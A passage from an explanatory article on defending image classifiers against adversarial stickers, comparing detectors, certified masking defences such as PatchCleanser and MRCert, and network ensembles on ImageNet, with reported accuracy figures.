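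These stickers were optimised on ResNet-50 for one picture each, without regard to SpaNN. The test with an informed attacker used a person detector instead of an ImageNet classifier. In that test, stickers that evaded SpaNN more often were less effective, and their effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same holds for universal stickers on ImageNet.

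Kumar and Agarwal tested whether a detector recognises stickers it was not trained on. They trained simple classifiers on features from VGG16 or a vision transformer to separate clean pictures from pictures with one of the ten ImageNet-Patch stickers. The best combination of features and classifier was 99.0 percent accurate on the sticker used in training, with VGG16's features, but the best average on the other nine stickers was 76.9 percent, with the transformer's features.

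A defender would train on all ten stickers rather than just one, so 76.9 percent may underestimate how well a practical detector would perform. But all ten came from the same method and the same three networks, and a sticker made in another way could differ from them more than they differ from one another. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew the detector.

False alarms are also a problem for any detector. If one picture in 1,000 contains a sticker and the detector wrongly flags 3 percent of clean pictures, it will raise about 30 false alarms for every real sticker.

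| Defence | Stickers made without regard to the defence | Stickers made with knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm clipping | Not tested | Tested on ImageNet |
| Meta adversarial training | Tested on Tiny ImageNet | Tested on Tiny ImageNet |
| SpaNN | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on person detection only |
| Kumar and Agarwal's detectors | Tested on ImageNet | Not tested |

### Hiding every place where a sticker could be

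Certified defences rely on a proof instead of tests. They guarantee the correct label for a given picture, whatever the sticker's pattern or position, up to an agreed sticker size. The guarantee covers both transferred stickers and stickers made with full knowledge of the defence.

PatchGuard's guarantee relies on BagNet's small receptive fields and on removing the highest-scoring area, which works well on ten easy classes. But *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that on the full ImageNet, PatchGuard labelled only 54.6 percent of clean pictures correctly and could guarantee correct labels for 26.0 percent against a sticker covering 2 percent of the picture. Cells that depend on so little of the picture often miss what distinguishes one class from another.

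PatchCleanser itself works with any classifier. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that at least one of them hides the whole sticker wherever it lies. A strip of nine pixels and a sticker two pixels wide are enough to show the principle. Four masks, each three pixels wide, cover every position:

| Mask | Pixels it hides | Sticker positions it hides completely |
|---|---|---|
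| A | 1–3 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4, 4–5 |
| C | 5–7 | 5–6, 6–7 |
| D | 7–9 | 7–8, 8–9 |

Suppose that a sticker lies on pixels 4 and 5 and that the network outputs "beagle" under all ten pairs of masks, counting each mask paired with itself. Four of the pairs include B, which hides the whole sticker. Under those four, the network receives only real pixels, so its output would be the same if the sticker had another pattern or weren't there at all. The sticker therefore can't be the source of "beagle". Likewise, if all ten outputs were "toaster", the network would be classifying the real pixels alone as a toaster.

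The defender doesn't need to know where the sticker is, because at least one mask hides it in every position. This only works if the sticker is within the size limit, since a sticker three pixels wide could lie on pixels 2 to 4, where no single mask would hide it.

Single masks would be enough for that argument. The second mask is needed when a sticker makes the answers differ, as in this invented case with a beagle:

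| First mask | Answer | After adding a second mask | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "fox" | "Beagle" with B, "fox" with the others | Reject "fox" |
| B | "beagle" | "Beagle" every time | Return "beagle" |
| C | "toaster" | Not checked | – |
| D | "toaster" | Not checked | – |

PatchCleanser checks each answer that differs from the majority and returns it if no second mask changes it. If none passes, it returns the majority answer. To certify a picture in advance, the researchers take a clean copy with a known label and check that the network is right under every pair of masks. If it is, no sticker of the agreed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, because the mask that hides the sticker gives the correct answer whichever second mask is added. PatchCleanser rejects any wrong minority answer because adding the mask that hides the sticker changes it.

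### How much can a certificate guarantee on ImageNet?

In its standard form, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks. To hide a 32-pixel sticker in a 224-pixel picture, each mask is 64 pixels wide, and a certificate requires the right answer for 666 combinations. With a vision transformer as the classifier, PatchCleanser was about 84 percent accurate on clean pictures, compared with 84.8 percent for the undefended network. The share of pictures with a certificate depends on the sticker's size:

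| Sticker | Share of the picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 22 pixels | 1% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 62.1% |
| About 39 pixels | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 20.5% |

With a ResNet as the classifier, certified accuracy against the 2 percent sticker was 53.0 percent. This is a lower bound, because a picture without a certificate may still get the right label, especially if the sticker was made for another network.

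The stickers that transfer best tend to be larger than those in the standard tests. A 50-pixel ImageNet-Patch sticker rotated by 22.5 degrees needs a square about 65 pixels wide to contain it, so the relevant guarantee is around 46 percent. The defender also has to choose a size limit before knowing how large the attacker's sticker will be.

Masking takes time. PatchCleanser needed 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. With fewer masks, it took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3 percent of pictures at the 2 percent size, while PatchGuard took 44 milliseconds. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that many certified defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. Its method runs a first stage with small receptive fields once, then applies the masks to the resulting feature map, so only the later layers run repeatedly. Making the first stage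 longer saves time but lowers accuracy. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5 percent for the 2 percent sticker, with only one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible sticker position six times, and a vote among the network's answers on the masked images decides the label. However, the paper's theorems prove only that six masks hide the sticker. They don't prove that the vote returns the network's answer on those six images, and by the paper's formula this setting needs 1,176 masks. The reported certified accuracy was highest when the masks covered each position just once, which suggests that it measures how well the network classifies masked images, not what an attacker can achieve. The 75.5 percent therefore isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1. The same paper cites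 64.9 percent for an earlier defence, MSGreedyCutout.

### Certifying a picture that may already contain a sticker

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test pictures with known labels, but a system in use receives unlabelled pictures, some of which may already contain a sticker. Certifying a picture only when every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked picture would remove the need for labels, but it would deny certificates to pictures whose answer a sticker has changed, which is where users need them most. If a sticker has changed "beagle" to "toaster", the mask that hides it restores "beagle", so the answers differ and the picture is not certified.

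*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this with up to four masks. If the label changes under some pair of masks, the method looks for a first mask after which two further masks never change the label, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if three further masks never change it either. The fourth mask is needed because the guarantee must cover every picture that differs from the received one by a single sticker. The clean original is one of those pictures, so a label that holds for all of them also holds for the original. The guarantee assumes that the received picture contains at most one sticker of the agreed size, and the label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the clean picture.

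The stronger guarantee applies to fewer pictures. In this table, the last column gives the share of ImageNet pictures that would receive a correct certificate both when clean and with any sticker of that size:

| Method | Sticker | Accuracy, clean | Certified, clean | Certified, clean and stickered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
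| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 pictures with actual stickers. With 32-pixel stickers, the undefended network labelled none of the pictures correctly. PatchCURE labelled 62.2 percent correctly but couldn't certify any, while MRCert labelled 49.0 percent correctly and certified 24.8 percent. Which is better depends on whether the system can handle an uncertified answer sensibly, such as by asking a person. Certifying all 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which is too slow for most live video.

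### Comparing the answers of several networks

A less demanding defence is to run two or three different networks and distrust the answer when they disagree. In Kumar and Agarwal's results for the ImageNet-Patch stickers, ResNet-50 gave the target class for 7.0 percent of pictures and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for 0.7 percent. As a rough estimate, a system that accepts an answer only if both networks agree would therefore accept the attacker's label for at most 0.7 percent of pictures.

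The transformer achieves that rate alone, and it was 82.7 percent accurate on the stickered pictures. ResNet-50 was 60.9 percent accurate, so both models were right on at most 60.9 percent of the pictures, and possibly on as few as 43.5 percent. Against these stickers, replacing ResNet-50 with the transformer would work better than combining them. Comparing their answers would be useful mainly for flagging possible attacks, or for guarding against a sticker that fools the transformer but not ResNet-50.

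A majority vote among similar networks is riskier. The sticker fools VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 11.7, 10.9 and 7.0 percent of pictures. If these successes were independent, it would fool at least two of the three, and therefore the vote, on about 2.7 percent of pictures. But they probably aren't independent, because a small or blurred object makes all three networks easier to fool. In the worst case compatible with these rates, the sticker would fool the vote on 14.9 percent of pictures, more often than it fools any single network.

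Ensemble training weakens this defence further, because it optimises the sticker to make several networks give the same wrong answer. For example, agreement among the five networks used to make the 2017 toaster sticker would not be evidence that their answer is right. A comparison helps most when the second network differs in both training and design from every network in the attacker's ensemble. Two adversarially trained networks may be a poor choice because they tend to be sensitive to the same regions of a picture.

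Even a well-chosen second network provides no guarantee, because one sticker can affect both networks' answers. But in PatchCleanser, at least one of the compared answers comes from a picture in which the sticker is completely hidden.
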